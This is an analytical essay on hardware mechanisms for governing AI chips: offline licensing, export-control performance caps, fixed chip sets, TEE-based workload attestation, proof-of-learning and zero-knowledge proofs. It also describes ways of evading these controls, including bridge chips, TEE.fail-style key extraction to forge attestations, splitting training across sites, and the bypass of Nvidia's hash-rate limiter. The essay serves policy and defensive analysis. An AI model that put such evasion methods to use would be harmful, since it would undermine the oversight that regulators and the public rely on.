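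Police demanded rapid access to escrowed keys, which ruled out the safest ways of storing them, but a licensor has no such deadline. If licenses are numbered, the licensor knows in advance what each chip's next license must contain, so it can sign early. A million chips on 18-day licenses would need about 20 million licenses a year. The licensor could sign them in a few sessions, return the signing key to a vault, and release each license only when it came due. Revocation would be as quick as before, because the licensor could still withhold the next license. A thief who broke into the store of signed licenses would get a limited number of them, each for one named chip.

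Random numbers remove this advantage, because nobody can sign a reply before the chip has generated its request. To calculate how unlikely a repeated number is, Petrie's 2025 paper assumes 1,000 blocks on each of a million chips and two licenses per block per day. That comes to two billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 a second. The licensor could combine many requests under one signature, but the key would still have to be available whenever chips restarted. Matthew Green's objection to keys in constant use therefore applies fully to this design, although stealing the key would still expose no data.

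The random numbers also have to be sent out of the data center. Petrie estimates the output at about 10 kilobytes and acknowledges that sending it may worry data centers that keep their machines off the internet. That is far too small to hold a large AI model, but it could hold about 300 encryption keys, and an owner who inspected it could not tell random numbers from encrypted secrets. Blocks that count with fuses avoid this problem as well, because the owner can predict each number they send and notice anything extra. Counting is therefore better for both storage and privacy where a chip has the memory for it. Petrie would mix the two kinds of block, since a flaw in one might not affect the other.

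Requiring several signatures makes theft harder still. Petrie gives the example of requiring two-thirds of the approved regulators to sign each license. If a license needs *k* of *n* signatures, a thief has to steal *k* keys, and any *n* − *k* + 1 regulators can stop the chips by refusing to sign. With nine regulators and a two-thirds rule, forging a license takes six keys and blocking one takes four refusals. If all nine had to sign, forgery would be harder, but a single regulator could stop every chip, by accident or as a means of coercion. The 1997 critics objected to the burden of splitting escrow keys, but that burden matters less here because a license that a chip needs next month can wait for a sixth signature.

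If thieves steal the private key, recovery depends on where the chip stores the matching public key. In the firmware design, the maker can replace the public key with an update. Owners who follow the rules will install it, but anyone using forged licenses will not. The 2025 design builds the public key into the circuit so that nobody can alter it, which also prevents the maker from replacing it after a theft. Petrie therefore suggests a different key for each batch of chips, so that a stolen key unlocks only one batch.

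### Rohlf's critique

The harder objections concern the chip rather than the key. The security researcher Chris Rohlf (2024) compared the RAND and CNAS proposals to digital rights management (DRM), the technology that film and game companies use to restrict what buyers can do with their copies. In both cases, the people the lock is meant to stop have possession of it.

The comparison is fair, but once someone unlocks a film, anyone can copy it at almost no cost, whereas unlocking an AI chip yields only one working chip, and a large training run needs thousands. Rohlf's test of a good design is therefore whether the second chip costs as much to unlock as the first. The total cost rises with every chip if each one requires its own laboratory work, but if all the chips share a software flaw, an attacker can develop one method and use it on all of them. Rohlf expects that the implementation would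 have to be "near perfect", and assumes that a determined state would obtain the firmware, search it for mistakes and try to steal the source code.

Petrie's 2025 design in effect addresses this, although Petrie does not mention Rohlf. Petrie argues that attackers lose their usual advantage of having to win only once when thousands of blocks each guard a different piece of the chip's work. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would occupy roughly 0.5% of a processor the size of an H100. This redundancy protects well against physical tampering but less well against a design error, since every copy of a faulty circuit has the same fault. Petrie therefore proposes several independently designed kinds of block, with mathematical proofs that each behaves as intended, although this means more designs to get right.

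Rohlf also doubts that makers could repair a flaw once attackers had found it, because the chips would be in an adversary's hands. CNAS had proposed that the security module force users to install patches. That can protect chips whose license check still works, but once an attacker has disabled the check on a chip, nothing forces its owner to update. O'Gara and colleagues add that AI chips stay in use for only about three years and that each generation can fix the flaws of the last, so attackers have to keep starting over.

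CNAS cited the iPhone's Secure Enclave, a separate security processor that has largely withstood attack, as an encouraging example of similar technology. Rohlf accepted that it has held up but pointed out that getting around an export control is worth far more than unlocking a phone, so attackers would spend far more on it. No existing example settles whether a chip license would hold up, because no commercial license has had to keep a state from using thousands of AI chips.

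Rohlf's last point is that licensing offers "no protection at all" unless every chip powerful enough to fall under the export rules has it, because buyers would choose chips without it. He noted that China had signalled plans for 18 or more semiconductor projects in 2024 alone. CNAS had already partly answered this objection, arguing that a few allied countries contain the supply chain for the most advanced chips and could agree to require the feature. O'Gara and colleagues concede that the stock of chips without any mechanism grows with every year of delay.

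A licensing rule still gives some protection if it pushes buyers towards slower or scarcer chips. But the most a license can deny anyone is the difference between the chip it controls and the best one available without it. If Chinese chips improve, that difference shrinks, and a foreign customer who is free to choose has less reason to accept a processor that depends on an American-signed license.

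### Chips that already need a license

Companies have sold hardware with license checks for commercial reasons. Intel's On Demand service let customers unlock features already built into its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon server processors. These features included circuits that speed up tasks such as moving or compressing data. Customers could make a one-time purchase or pay for metered use.

Many in the industry disliked Intel On Demand. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative*, their main complaint was that Intel seemed to be charging customers again for circuits they had already bought. Intel archived the supporting code in November 2025 and removed most of the documents from its website, and the outlet concluded that the company had abandoned the project. On Demand shows that a maker can put licensed functions into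 a mass-produced server chip. Its reception also supports Clipper's lesson that buyers can reject a feature for reasons that have little to do with security.

Nvidia's virtual-GPU software is a closer precedent. It lets several users share one graphics processor, and customers need licenses for it. According to Nvidia's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide*, when a virtual machine cannot get a license, its virtual GPU starts at full capability. After 20 minutes, the software limits graphics to 15 frames per second and slows programs that use CUDA, Nvidia's platform for general computing on its chips. After 24 hours, it limits graphics to three frames per second, and CUDA stops working.

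The product shows that business customers will accept computing that stops without a valid license, at least when they know the terms and trust the seller. It is consistent with Nvidia's objection to kill switches, because the customer chooses the software, and in some configurations only the contract enforces the license.

Nvidia's software also gives a user without a license a day before computing stops, whereas Petrie's chip won't start without one. A licensor could use Nvidia's gradual approach to soften the effect of a late license, but if the grace period began again at every restart, a smuggler would get another day of computing each time. Nvidia's licenses also come from a server over a network and go back to it when the virtual machine shuts down, so they provide no experience with the offline part of the scheme.

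Work in 2025 and 2026 has produced more designs for AI chips under a regulator's control, but no reported pilot. Petrie's security blocks are still only designs, and *Resourced Authority* treats the license as a component without building one. *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, a call for research proposals, still sought designs and prototypes that could be in use within one to five years. It favoured firmware updates and additions to existing chips over designs that need a new processor, so Petrie's 2024 firmware version fits the call better than the stronger hardware that followed it.

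## Do fixed performance caps avoid the problem by having no key at all?

A performance cap needs no licensor because the maker sets it once, at the factory. The cap can reduce arithmetic speed, which slows all work, or interconnect bandwidth (the rate at which chips exchange data), which mainly slows large training runs. It can also limit how many chips work together, so that small clusters run at full speed and large ones are impossible.

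Much of the case against key escrow does not apply to a fixed cap on speed or bandwidth. There is no key to steal, and neither a government nor a corrupt employee can order a chip to slow down if it cannot receive commands. The cap transmits no data, and the owner can measure it as soon as the chip arrives. It also adds little complexity, because chipmakers already sell one design at several levels of performance.

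### Circuits, fuses, firmware and drivers

Whether a cap has no key depends on how the maker builds it. The most secure method is to leave out the circuits or links that would make the chip faster, which leaves nothing to unlock. Makers can also burn fuses that disable parts of a finished chip. Nobody can restore a burned fuse, but the disabled circuits are still there, and an attacker with a good laboratory might be able to bypass the fuse on one chip at a time.

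A cap in firmware has a key, because whoever holds the maker's signing key can lift or tighten the cap with an update. A cap in a driver, the program the operating system uses to control the chip, is even weaker because the driver runs on a machine the owner controls. Owners have often undone limits that software could change. In 2009, for example, some buyers of AMD's three-core Phenom II processors found that a motherboard setting turned the disabled fourth core back on.

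Nvidia's Lite Hash Rate limiter, introduced in February 2021, relied on both firmware and a driver. Cryptocurrency miners were buying up graphics cards during a shortage, and Nvidia wanted to keep some for gamers. When the RTX 3060 card detected the pattern of calculations used to mine Ethereum, it cut the mining rate by about half, while games ran at full speed. Nvidia said that the driver, the firmware and the chip checked one another so that users could not remove the limit.

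The first version lasted less than three weeks before Nvidia released a test driver that mistakenly left the limiter off. A revised version lasted longer, but by August 2021 mining programs had recovered about 70% of full speed on some cards. Hackers who broke into Nvidia in February 2022 demanded that it remove the limiter, and that May the mining company NiceHash released software that restored nearly full speed. The limiter no longer had a purpose after Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022.

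Nvidia's limiter was fairer than an ordinary cap because it slowed miners and spared almost everyone else. But it had to recognize a workload that miners could rewrite, so Nvidia had to keep revising the limiter, and in doing so could switch it off by accident. AI training would be harder for a similar limiter to recognize, because training a model, answering its users' questions and some scientific computing all consist largely of the same matrix multiplications.

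### What happened when export rules set the caps

US export rules provide better evidence about fixed caps, because Nvidia has repeatedly designed chips to fit them. The first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), restricted sales of advanced chips to China. A chip needed an export license if it reached an arithmetic score of 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more.

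A revision a year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), replaced the score with a clearer one, total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second × bits in each number

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Makers' advertised speeds already count it as two operations, so multiplying the advertised speed by the number of bits gives the TPP. The H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824. It works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP there is the same. The H20, a chip that Nvidia designed for China, performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368. With the threshold still at 4,800, the H100 has more than three times the threshold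 TPP and the H20 has about half.

Nvidia's specifications for the versions used in large servers show what it gave up in each chip:

| Chip | TPP | Link to other chips (GB/s) | Memory speed (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2.0 |
| A800 (for China) | 4,992 | 400 | 2.0 |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | 3.35 |
| H800 (for China) | 15,824 | 400 | 3.35 |
| H20 (for China) | 2,368 | 900 | 4.0 |
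| H200 | 15,824 | 900 | 4.8 |

The 2022 rule restricted only chips that met both tests, so Nvidia just needed a chip that failed one. About a month after the rule, it announced the A800, which matched the A100's arithmetic performance but had slower links to other chips. It followed with the H800 in 2023.

The Chinese company DeepSeek later showed how much a buyer could do with such a chip. It reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, using about 2.8 million chip-hours, or roughly 57 days on the whole cluster. In a later paper, its engineers explained that they avoided splitting single calculations across several chips, a common technique, because the reduced links made it inefficient. DeepSeek did not publish a comparison with H100s, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the cap slowed training. The cap also applied only to the links inside each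 server. DeepSeek measured those links, even after the reduction, as about three times as fast as the network between servers.

By then the US government had dropped interconnect bandwidth as a test in its October 2023 revision of the rule, according to JD Supra's *Commerce Department Strengthens Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Controls* and the National Law Review. Without that test, the A800 and H800 were over the limit. However, the Bureau of Industry and Security's own document includes a reply to a commenter stating that the test remained.

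The revision also added a test of performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The law firm Baker McKenzie says this was meant to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips to match one restricted chip. Export Compliance Daily reports that a new lower tier of restricted data-center chips covers those with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The H20's TPP is 32 below the first threshold. If its area is the same as the H100's, 814 square millimetres, its density is 2.9, just below the second test's 3.2. Nvidia evidently designed the chip to fit just under the new limits.

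The H20 is weak at arithmetic, but its memory is faster than the H100's. Memory speed often matters more when a model answers a question, because the chip has to read the model from memory again and again. In April 2025 the US government required a license for the H20 after all, citing its memory and interconnect bandwidth, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for inventory it could no longer sell. The government relented that summer, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15% of the revenue from H20 sales.

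In January 2026 the government went further and agreed to consider sales of the H200, which has no cap. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) describes the conditions that replaced the technical limit. Shipments to China may not exceed half of the equivalent shipments to American users. Buyers must be screened, and they may not resell the chips or let unauthorized outsiders use them remotely. Some researchers estimated that China could buy nearly a million H200s on these terms, more than twice the number of comparable chips they expected Chinese factories to make that year. Officials never had to check that an H20 was still capped, but Tang and Tran doubt that they can audit the H200 conditions once the chips are in China.

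### Limits of a fixed limit

The same history shows the drawback of having no authority over a chip after it is sold. The 2023 rule stopped new sales of the H800 but did not affect those already in Chinese data centers, and DeepSeek published V3 fourteen months later. Fixed caps also stay in place when policy loosens. An H20 bought in 2024 is still limited to its original performance, even though its owner might now get permission to buy a chip with more than six times its arithmetic speed. In either case, a licensor could have changed what the chips already sold were allowed to do.

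Caps also slow every user equally, so an H20 is as slow for a hospital as for a weapons laboratory. Judging by its rated power, it also uses nearly four times as much electricity as an H100 for each unit of arithmetic. A determined buyer can partly make up for the cap by buying more chips. About seven H20s match the arithmetic speed of one H100, but they take up more space and are harder to program. Caps therefore hurt ordinary customers most, because they can least afford the extra chips.

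Exporters can spare friendly customers by selling them uncapped chips, but the rule then depends on where those chips go. Burga points out in *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* that export controls do nothing to make a chip less useful once it has been smuggled. A cap built into every chip sold anywhere would limit smuggled chips too, but it would slow all AI work.

Better algorithms weaken a cap on arithmetic over time, much as faster computers weakened partial key escrow. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to train a language model to a given standard halves about every eight months. The H100 is 6.7 times as fast as the H20, a gap of about 2.7 halvings. At the estimated rate, about 22 months of progress would let H20 owners do work that once needed the same number of H100s.

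Owners of H100s benefit from the same progress, though, so the H20 stays equally far behind. A fixed cap can therefore preserve a lead over a rival, which is one aim of export controls, but it cannot keep a particular dangerous ability out of reach for long. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, which aims to keep such abilities out of reach, suggests that an expert panel regularly revise the thresholds. The panel could change the rule for new chips but not the caps in chips already sold.

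Having no key also doesn't guarantee trust. In July 2025, the Chinese regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip with a fixed performance cap. Buyers could measure how slow the chip was, but they had no simple way to confirm that Nvidia had added nothing besides the cap.

### The fixed set

A limit on how many chips can work together would hurt ordinary buyers less, because most of them never need thousands of chips at once. The Bureau of Industry and Security asked for such designs in October 2023, offering to exempt chips that could not be joined into clusters large enough to train powerful models. In its example, up to 256 AI chips exchange data with each other at full speed, but the group's connection to the outside is limited to 1 GB/s in at least one direction. Limiting one direction is enough because groups of chips training a model together have to both send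 and receive updates. RAND developed the idea in a 2024 paper on hardware mechanisms, calling it a "fixed set".

Burga proposes to reward makers for adding such features. Under a January 2025 rule that the government abandoned that May, companies in many countries could each have imported chips with a combined TPP of 26.9 million a year, equal to 1,700 H100s, without a license. Burga would have cut this allowance to about 200 H100s for less trusted destinations, unless the chips had approved security features. He lists fixed sets among these features. Makers would have had to show that removing the features was costly, for example because the cost rose with the number of chips. He would not rely on the features for sales to China or Russia, whose governments could afford to defeat them.

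Nobody has established what size of chip set and what bandwidth would work. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found no quantitative analysis of which bandwidth limit would stop the largest training runs while allowing legitimate scientific computing. By DeepSeek's figures, V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s. A single set of 256 H800s could supply that in about 15 months, if the model and its working data fitted on that many chips. With chips two and a half times as fast, it would take six months. A limit on the number of chips therefore loosens with each new generation unless the rule-maker also lowers the number.

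The 1 GB/s limit has a similar problem. V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. If two sets trained copies of it together and exchanged an update for every parameter after each step, at two bytes each, they would send about 1,340 gigabytes. At 1 GB/s that takes 22 minutes, far too long for steps that normally take seconds or minutes. But *Toward a Global Regime* cites research in which Google DeepMind trained models of comparable quality with a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. The same reduction here would cut the average transfer time to about 13 seconds per step. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections.

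Estimates of how soon a fixed set could be ready differ because the limits can be built outside the chip or inside it. *Toward a Global Regime* puts the remaining research at less than a year, mainly for external limits such as slow cables and physically separate groups of machines. An owner could undo these limits by installing better cables, so inspectors would have to keep checking. Ansari also considers external limits a near-term option, but calls limits inside the chip speculative.

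### Why the keys come back

A chip in a fixed set needs a way to recognize its partners so that it can treat them differently from all other chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security suggested that each device sign its messages to the others with a private key held in a tamper-proof root of trust. If the maker creates the keys in the factory, fixes the list of members and keeps no copies of the keys, nobody can change the set later. The design then has many separate keys instead of one master key, so a stolen key exposes only one set.

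The owner, however, has physical access to every chip and may need to break only a few. O'Gara and colleagues describe how a compromised chip could act as a bridge, passing combined training updates between sets that are supposed to be separate. Under offline licensing, an owner has to defeat the control on every chip they want to run without permission, whereas one bridge per set might be enough to join 256 chips to a larger cluster. The fixed set therefore does badly on Rohlf's test, which is that the second chip should be as hard to unlock as the first.

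Replacing broken chips is another difficulty, because somebody has to hold the key that authorizes the remaining chips to accept new ones. If 5% of chips fail each year, a sealed set of 256 has about 220 working chips after three years. O'Gara and colleagues list secure replacement as an unsolved problem. A maker could avoid it by including spare chips in each set, which costs more but keeps the set closed.

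The alternative they describe is an adjustable cap, which requires a permanent authority from the start. Each chip limits how many others it will communicate with, and a regulator can raise or lower that limit by sending a signed instruction. This fixes the main faults of a fixed cap, since the regulator can give a trusted laboratory a higher limit and lower everyone's limits as algorithms improve. But the signing key is more dangerous than a license key. A stolen license key can only let chips run, while a thief with the signing key could lower the limits in a working data center and break up its clusters.

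Encrypting the traffic between chips would make either kind of limit harder to evade, because a chip without the right key could not read what the others sent. It would also protect customers from anyone who taps the cables to steal a model. O'Gara and colleagues note that the H100 already has encryption circuits for its connection to the host computer, and they suggest controlling cluster size by choosing who receives the decryption keys. But those keys would decrypt the owner's data, so a regulator that issued them and kept copies would be running a key escrow system. To avoid this, the regulator could sign only a list of which chips belong together, and the chips could agree on fresh encryption keys among themselves and delete them after use.

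## Can a chip prove facts about a workload without revealing its content?

Licenses and caps limit a chip without anyone knowing what it is computing, but some rules depend on the computation itself. The European Union's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 operations. Ansari points out that regulators rely on the companies' own figures for this. Workload attestation would replace companies' claims with signed evidence from their hardware. The evidence might show that a training run stayed below the threshold, or that a company ran a particular safety test on a particular model, without revealing the model or its data.

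### From a device key to a single answer

Attestation relies on hashes, which are short fingerprints of files. Anyone who has a file can compute its hash, but nobody can work back from the hash to the file, or make a different file with the same hash. O'Gara and colleagues describe how a chip could sign measurements of its own activity. A full attestation works as follows:

1. Each chip holds a private key that never leaves it. The maker signs a certificate stating that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip.
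2. When the chip starts a job, it computes hashes of its firmware and of the program it is about to run. Engineers call these hashes measurements.
3. The program processes the private data and produces one short result.
4. The chip signs a report containing the measurements, the result and a random number from the verifier, which prevents anyone from reusing an old report.
5. The verifier checks the signature and the maker's certificate, then compares the measurements with those of programs it has approved.

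The program has to run in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor that keeps code and data hidden from the machine's operator. Otherwise the operator could change the result before the chip signed it.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) applies this to safety tests. A company does not want to hand over its model, and an auditor does not want to reveal the test questions in case the company trains on them. In the paper's design, a TEE starts from software that anyone can inspect, creates a fresh encryption key and proves that it has done so. The company and the auditor check the proof, then encrypt their files so that only the TEE can open them. The TEE runs the test and publishes a signed record of the model's hash, the test's hash and the score. If the company later offers the model from another TEE, users can compare its hash with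 the record to confirm that it is the model that was tested.

The verifier learns those two hashes, the score, and which hardware and firmware produced the score, but not the model, the questions or the individual answers. Some information still leaks. The certificate identifies the chip, so a verifier who collects many reports can work out which machines a company owns and when they were busy. The model's hash lets anyone who obtains a copy of the model recognize it. A verifier who can keep asking whether a figure is above or below a new threshold can also narrow it to about a thousandth of its original range in ten queries.

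The score can leak data too. The company cannot read the auditor's test program, which could hide part of the model in the last digits of a long decimal. Restricting the score to a whole percentage from 0 to 100 prevents most of this leakage, because such a score carries less than seven bits.

### Trusted execution environments on AI chips

TEEs were expensive for AI until recently. The prototype by Schnabl and colleagues ran a compressed version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on ordinary processors in Amazon's cloud. Processing 100,000 tokens (word fragments) cost $5.80, compared with $0.12 on a graphics processor (GPU) without a TEE. Using ordinary processors multiplied the cost by about 22, and the TEE doubled it again.

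Newer GPUs have their own TEEs, which remove most of that slowdown. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) tested a server with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs and Intel processors. Intel's TEE protects the software that feeds the GPUs, Nvidia's protects the GPUs and the links between them, and the verifier checks a report from each. With well-configured software, answering users' questions was about 1–3% slower than without protection, though unsuitable settings raised the slowdown to 30–40%. Training models of about 40 billion parameters was 10–13% slower, and 24% slower in one run that used 8-bit numbers. Encrypting traffic between chips caused nearly all of the training slowdown.

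Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, measured only speed, not whether the protection holds against an attacker. They also used only one server, whereas the largest training runs use thousands of chips in many servers. In Nvidia's protected mode, a network card cannot read a GPU's memory directly, so data going to another server must take a slower route through the main processor. In April 2026 Ansari judged that attesting large workloads still needed research, partly because Nvidia's protection covered only one GPU at a time. The B200 test answers that objection for a single server but not for a large cluster.

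Cloud companies already sell a version of this kind of proof for models that answer questions. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft Azure service that runs a language model in a trusted execution environment (TEE) and publishes a list of the model and software versions it has approved.

### Recording a training run and repeating parts of it

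Training is a long series of small updates to a model's parameters, so a verifier can also check it by repeating some of the updates from the developer's records. Hengrui Jia and colleagues introduced this method, called proof-of-learning, in 2021. The developer regularly saves the parameters and records which data the model trained on between saves. It also publishes a hash of each saved copy, called a commitment because the developer cannot alter the copy afterwards without changing the hash. The verifier picks a few stretches of training, repeats them and checks that they lead from one saved copy to the next. A related method, proof-of-training-data, aims to establish which data went into the model and which did not.

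Anyone who repeats an update to check it needs the data and the parameters. Yonadav Shavit therefore proposed in 2023 that the two sides run the check on a neutral cluster they both trust. The commitments prevent the developer from rewriting the record, but the data stays private only if the cluster is secure.

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, moved the work of repeating training updates onto the developer's machines. Their system stores a compact fingerprint of the model's parameters after every update and repeats a random sample of updates while training continues. An outsider needs to check only the resulting record. Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. With 1% of updates repeated, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory.

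Random checks are more likely to catch cheating that involves many updates than cheating that involves only a few. If a system repeats each update with probability 1%, the chance that *k* dishonest updates all escape repetition is 0.99^*k*. That is 99% for one update, 37% for 100 and 1% for 459. The fingerprints also catch many changes to the parameters that repetition would miss.

The verifier in this system needs the initial training state and the finished model, so the system is better suited to companies that publish their models than to those that keep them secret. The fast version also depends on a checking program that runs on the developer's machine. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer cannot forge or alter this program because its code is deliberately scrambled, which is weak protection against a rich company or a state that wants to break the rule. *Verifying International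 Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists detecting code and data designed to fool checks that rerun only part of a workload as an unsolved problem for all such methods.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. The developer turns the computation into equations, commits to the hidden numbers and answers random checks that a false result would almost certainly fail. The verifier does not have to trust a chip or its maker, so this method avoids more of the objections to key escrow than any other kind of attestation.

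It is also by far the slowest way to check training. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier system, Kaizen, needs 882 seconds to prove one training step of an image model with 10 million parameters. At that rate, proving a run of 100,000 steps would take 2.8 years. Proofs are more practical for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) that changes only a small set of added parameters. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds per step, or about two to four days for 10,000 steps.

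Liang and colleagues prove only how the finished model performs, which avoids the computation needed to prove how it was trained. The developer commits to the model before the auditor chooses the test, so the developer cannot adjust the model to suit the questions. For models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, they estimate that a proof covering 512 tokens takes 41 to 59 seconds, rising to 131 seconds at 13 billion parameters. The auditor can check the proof in under half a second. They estimated these figures by adding up timings of separate operations on synthetic data, because they did not run a complete proof.

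Such a proof does not establish how much computation or what data the developer used to train the model. The developer also sees the questions after committing to a model, so the auditor needs new ones for the next model. Even a perfect zero-knowledge proof can expose something private, depending on the question. If the auditor asks how well the model predicts a particular passage of text, an unusually good prediction suggests that the passage was in the training data.

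| Method | Largest model | Added cost | What it proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE (Asad and Grunseid) | About 43 billion parameters in training, on one server | 10–13% more time, 24% in one run | An approved program ran |
| Record and repeat 1% (Liu and Sharma) | 2 billion | Up to 19% more time | The recorded updates produced the model |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training (Kaizen) | 10 million | About 15 minutes per step | Each step followed the rules |
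| Zero-knowledge proof of a test (Liang and colleagues) | 13 billion | 131 seconds per 512 tokens | The model's score |

Liu and Sharma cite a June 2026 paper in which Pierre Peigné and colleagues argue that zero-knowledge verification is possible for the largest training runs. However, DeepSeek's V3 model has about 66,000 times as many parameters as the model Kaizen was built to handle.

### Proving that a run stayed under a limit

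Suppose that a developer wants to prove that a training run used fewer than 10^25 operations, and that the run resembled V3's, with 2,048 H800 chips working for about 57 days. At 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second for each chip, the whole cluster could have performed at most:

2,048 × 989 × 10^12 × 57 × 86,400 ≈ 9.97 × 10^24

This is just under the limit, but DeepSeek did most of V3's arithmetic on 8-bit numbers, which the chip handles twice as fast, so the true maximum is about 2 × 10^25. A signed record of running time alone therefore can't prove that V3 stayed under the limit. The usual estimate of the operations actually performed is six times the number of parameters in use times the number of training tokens. V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10^24, a third of the limit. To prove this lower figure, the chips would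 have to count operations as well as time.

If they had meters that their owner could not reset, the proof would go like this:

1. Before the run, the developer gives the verifier the public keys of all 2,048 chips.
2. Each chip records the hashes of its firmware and the training program, and its meter counts operations.
3. At the end, each chip signs its total, along with hashes of the starting model and the finished one.
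4. An approved program in a TEE checks the 2,048 signatures, adds up the totals and compares the sum with 10^25. It then issues a signed "yes" or "no" with the finished model's hash.
5. The verifier checks the signature and the program's hash. It learns that the total was below 10^25, but not what the total was.

Ansari classes secure meters of this kind as needing research and development. Even with them, and with every signature valid, the verifier would have to take the following statements on trust:

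- The maker certified only genuine chips, and nobody has copied their private keys.
- The owner did not tamper with the meters or the TEE.
- The meters count every kind of arithmetic that the chips can do.
- The approved firmware and programs do what their descriptions say.
- No other chips took part in the run.
- The starting model had no earlier training.
- The model now in use is the one whose hash is in the report.
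- Models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations do not pose the danger that the rule is meant to prevent.

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust the maker, the keys and the meters, but the verifier would still have to trust that the equations describe the training correctly. The proof also would not reveal whether other chips were involved. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a developer could divide the work among several data centers, and a chip cannot report on machines it has never communicated with. Baker and colleagues therefore separate checking the work a developer declares from finding work it has hidden, for which they would use other methods, including network taps and power sensors.

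A dishonest developer could use the starting model to evade the limit more simply. It could run 9 × 10^24 operations of training at one site, then declare the result a starting model and train it for another 9 × 10^24 operations at a second site. Both reports would be accurate, but the finished model would have taken almost twice the limit. The verifier can prevent this by requiring the developer to start from random parameters that anyone can reproduce using a published method.

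The two sides also have to agree on what counts as an operation. Developers often repeat calculations during training to save memory. A meter would count the repeats but the usual formula does not, so an honest developer could pass under one count and fail under the other.

### Physical access defeats current protections

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that someone with physical access to a server could use against commercial TEEs. Intel's TEEs are called SGX and TDX, and AMD's is called SEV.

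| Attack | Published | Cost | Products affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | Under €50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV, on servers with older memory |
| WireTap | By October 2025 | About $1,000 | Intel SGX, on servers with older memory |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Under $1,000 | Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, on servers with current memory, and Nvidia's GPU attestation |

Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM, an attack that KU Leuven said could extract protected data without leaving a trace. KU Leuven named maintenance staff and government surveillance agencies as possible attackers. The Hacker News (2025) reported that another attack, WireTap, could undermine both the secrecy and the integrity of services that relied on SGX.

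TEE.fail matters most for workload attestation. The researchers obtained secret attestation keys, including some from "fully updated machines in trusted status" (quoted in The Hacker News). Nvidia's GPU protection depends on the TEE in the server's main processor, so the stolen keys also undermined the GPU's attestation. An attacker could run an AI workload without protection while the verifier received a valid report. *πCreds* (2026), which proposes a TEE-based system, concedes that extracting a key this way "completely invalidates attestation guarantees".

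Intel and AMD replied that they do not promise their products will resist physical attacks. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6 as affected, and says that the research does not change this position. SC Media reported that neither company planned to fix TEE.fail. SecurityWeek reported that, after Battering RAM, Intel said an encryption feature on some Xeon processors could give extra protection and urged customers to guard their machines. The researchers confirmed that no software or firmware update could repair the flaw.

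The makers' position is reasonable for cloud computing, where the customer mainly fears other customers, hackers and curious staff. The cloud company owns the building, keeps strangers away from the servers and would lose business if it attacked its customers. *TEE Anchor* (2026) finds that machines in closely guarded data centers are harder to attack. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, adds that customers have to trust the cloud company to protect the hardware because the TEE cannot.

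Under a rule about AI training, however, the likely attacker is the data center's owner, who also employs the guards. TEE.fail also requires control of the server's operating system, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), but the owner already has that. The same equipment works on one server after another, so current TEEs do badly on Rohlf's test.

Better hardware could make such attacks much harder. The survey explains that makers gave up physical resistance so that TEEs could protect terabytes of memory with little loss of speed. *TEE Anchor* notes that an earlier Intel design for consumer computers resisted this class of attack. But a new design would not help with servers already sold, and the GPU would need its own protection. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of Nvidia's system, lists sophisticated physical attacks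 on the GPU among those the system does not aim to stop. Until hardware resists these attacks, a verifier who distrusts the owner needs inspectors at the data center or a neutral cluster for the checks.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same check on TEEs from several makers, so that a cheater would have to defeat all of them to forge a result. But an attacker could read the hidden data by breaking only one. In 2025, one line of research also defeated both Intel's and AMD's TEEs, so using several makers may add less safety than it appears to.

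### The maker's keys and the verifier's question

Workload attestation lets a verifier check a fact about a workload without seeing its data, and nobody has to keep a key that decrypts a developer's files. A stolen attestation key, like a stolen license key, mainly hurts the people relying on the rule, because the thief can use it to make false reports. The one exception is in the safety-test design, where a developer who hosts the TEE and breaks into it can read the auditor's secret questions.

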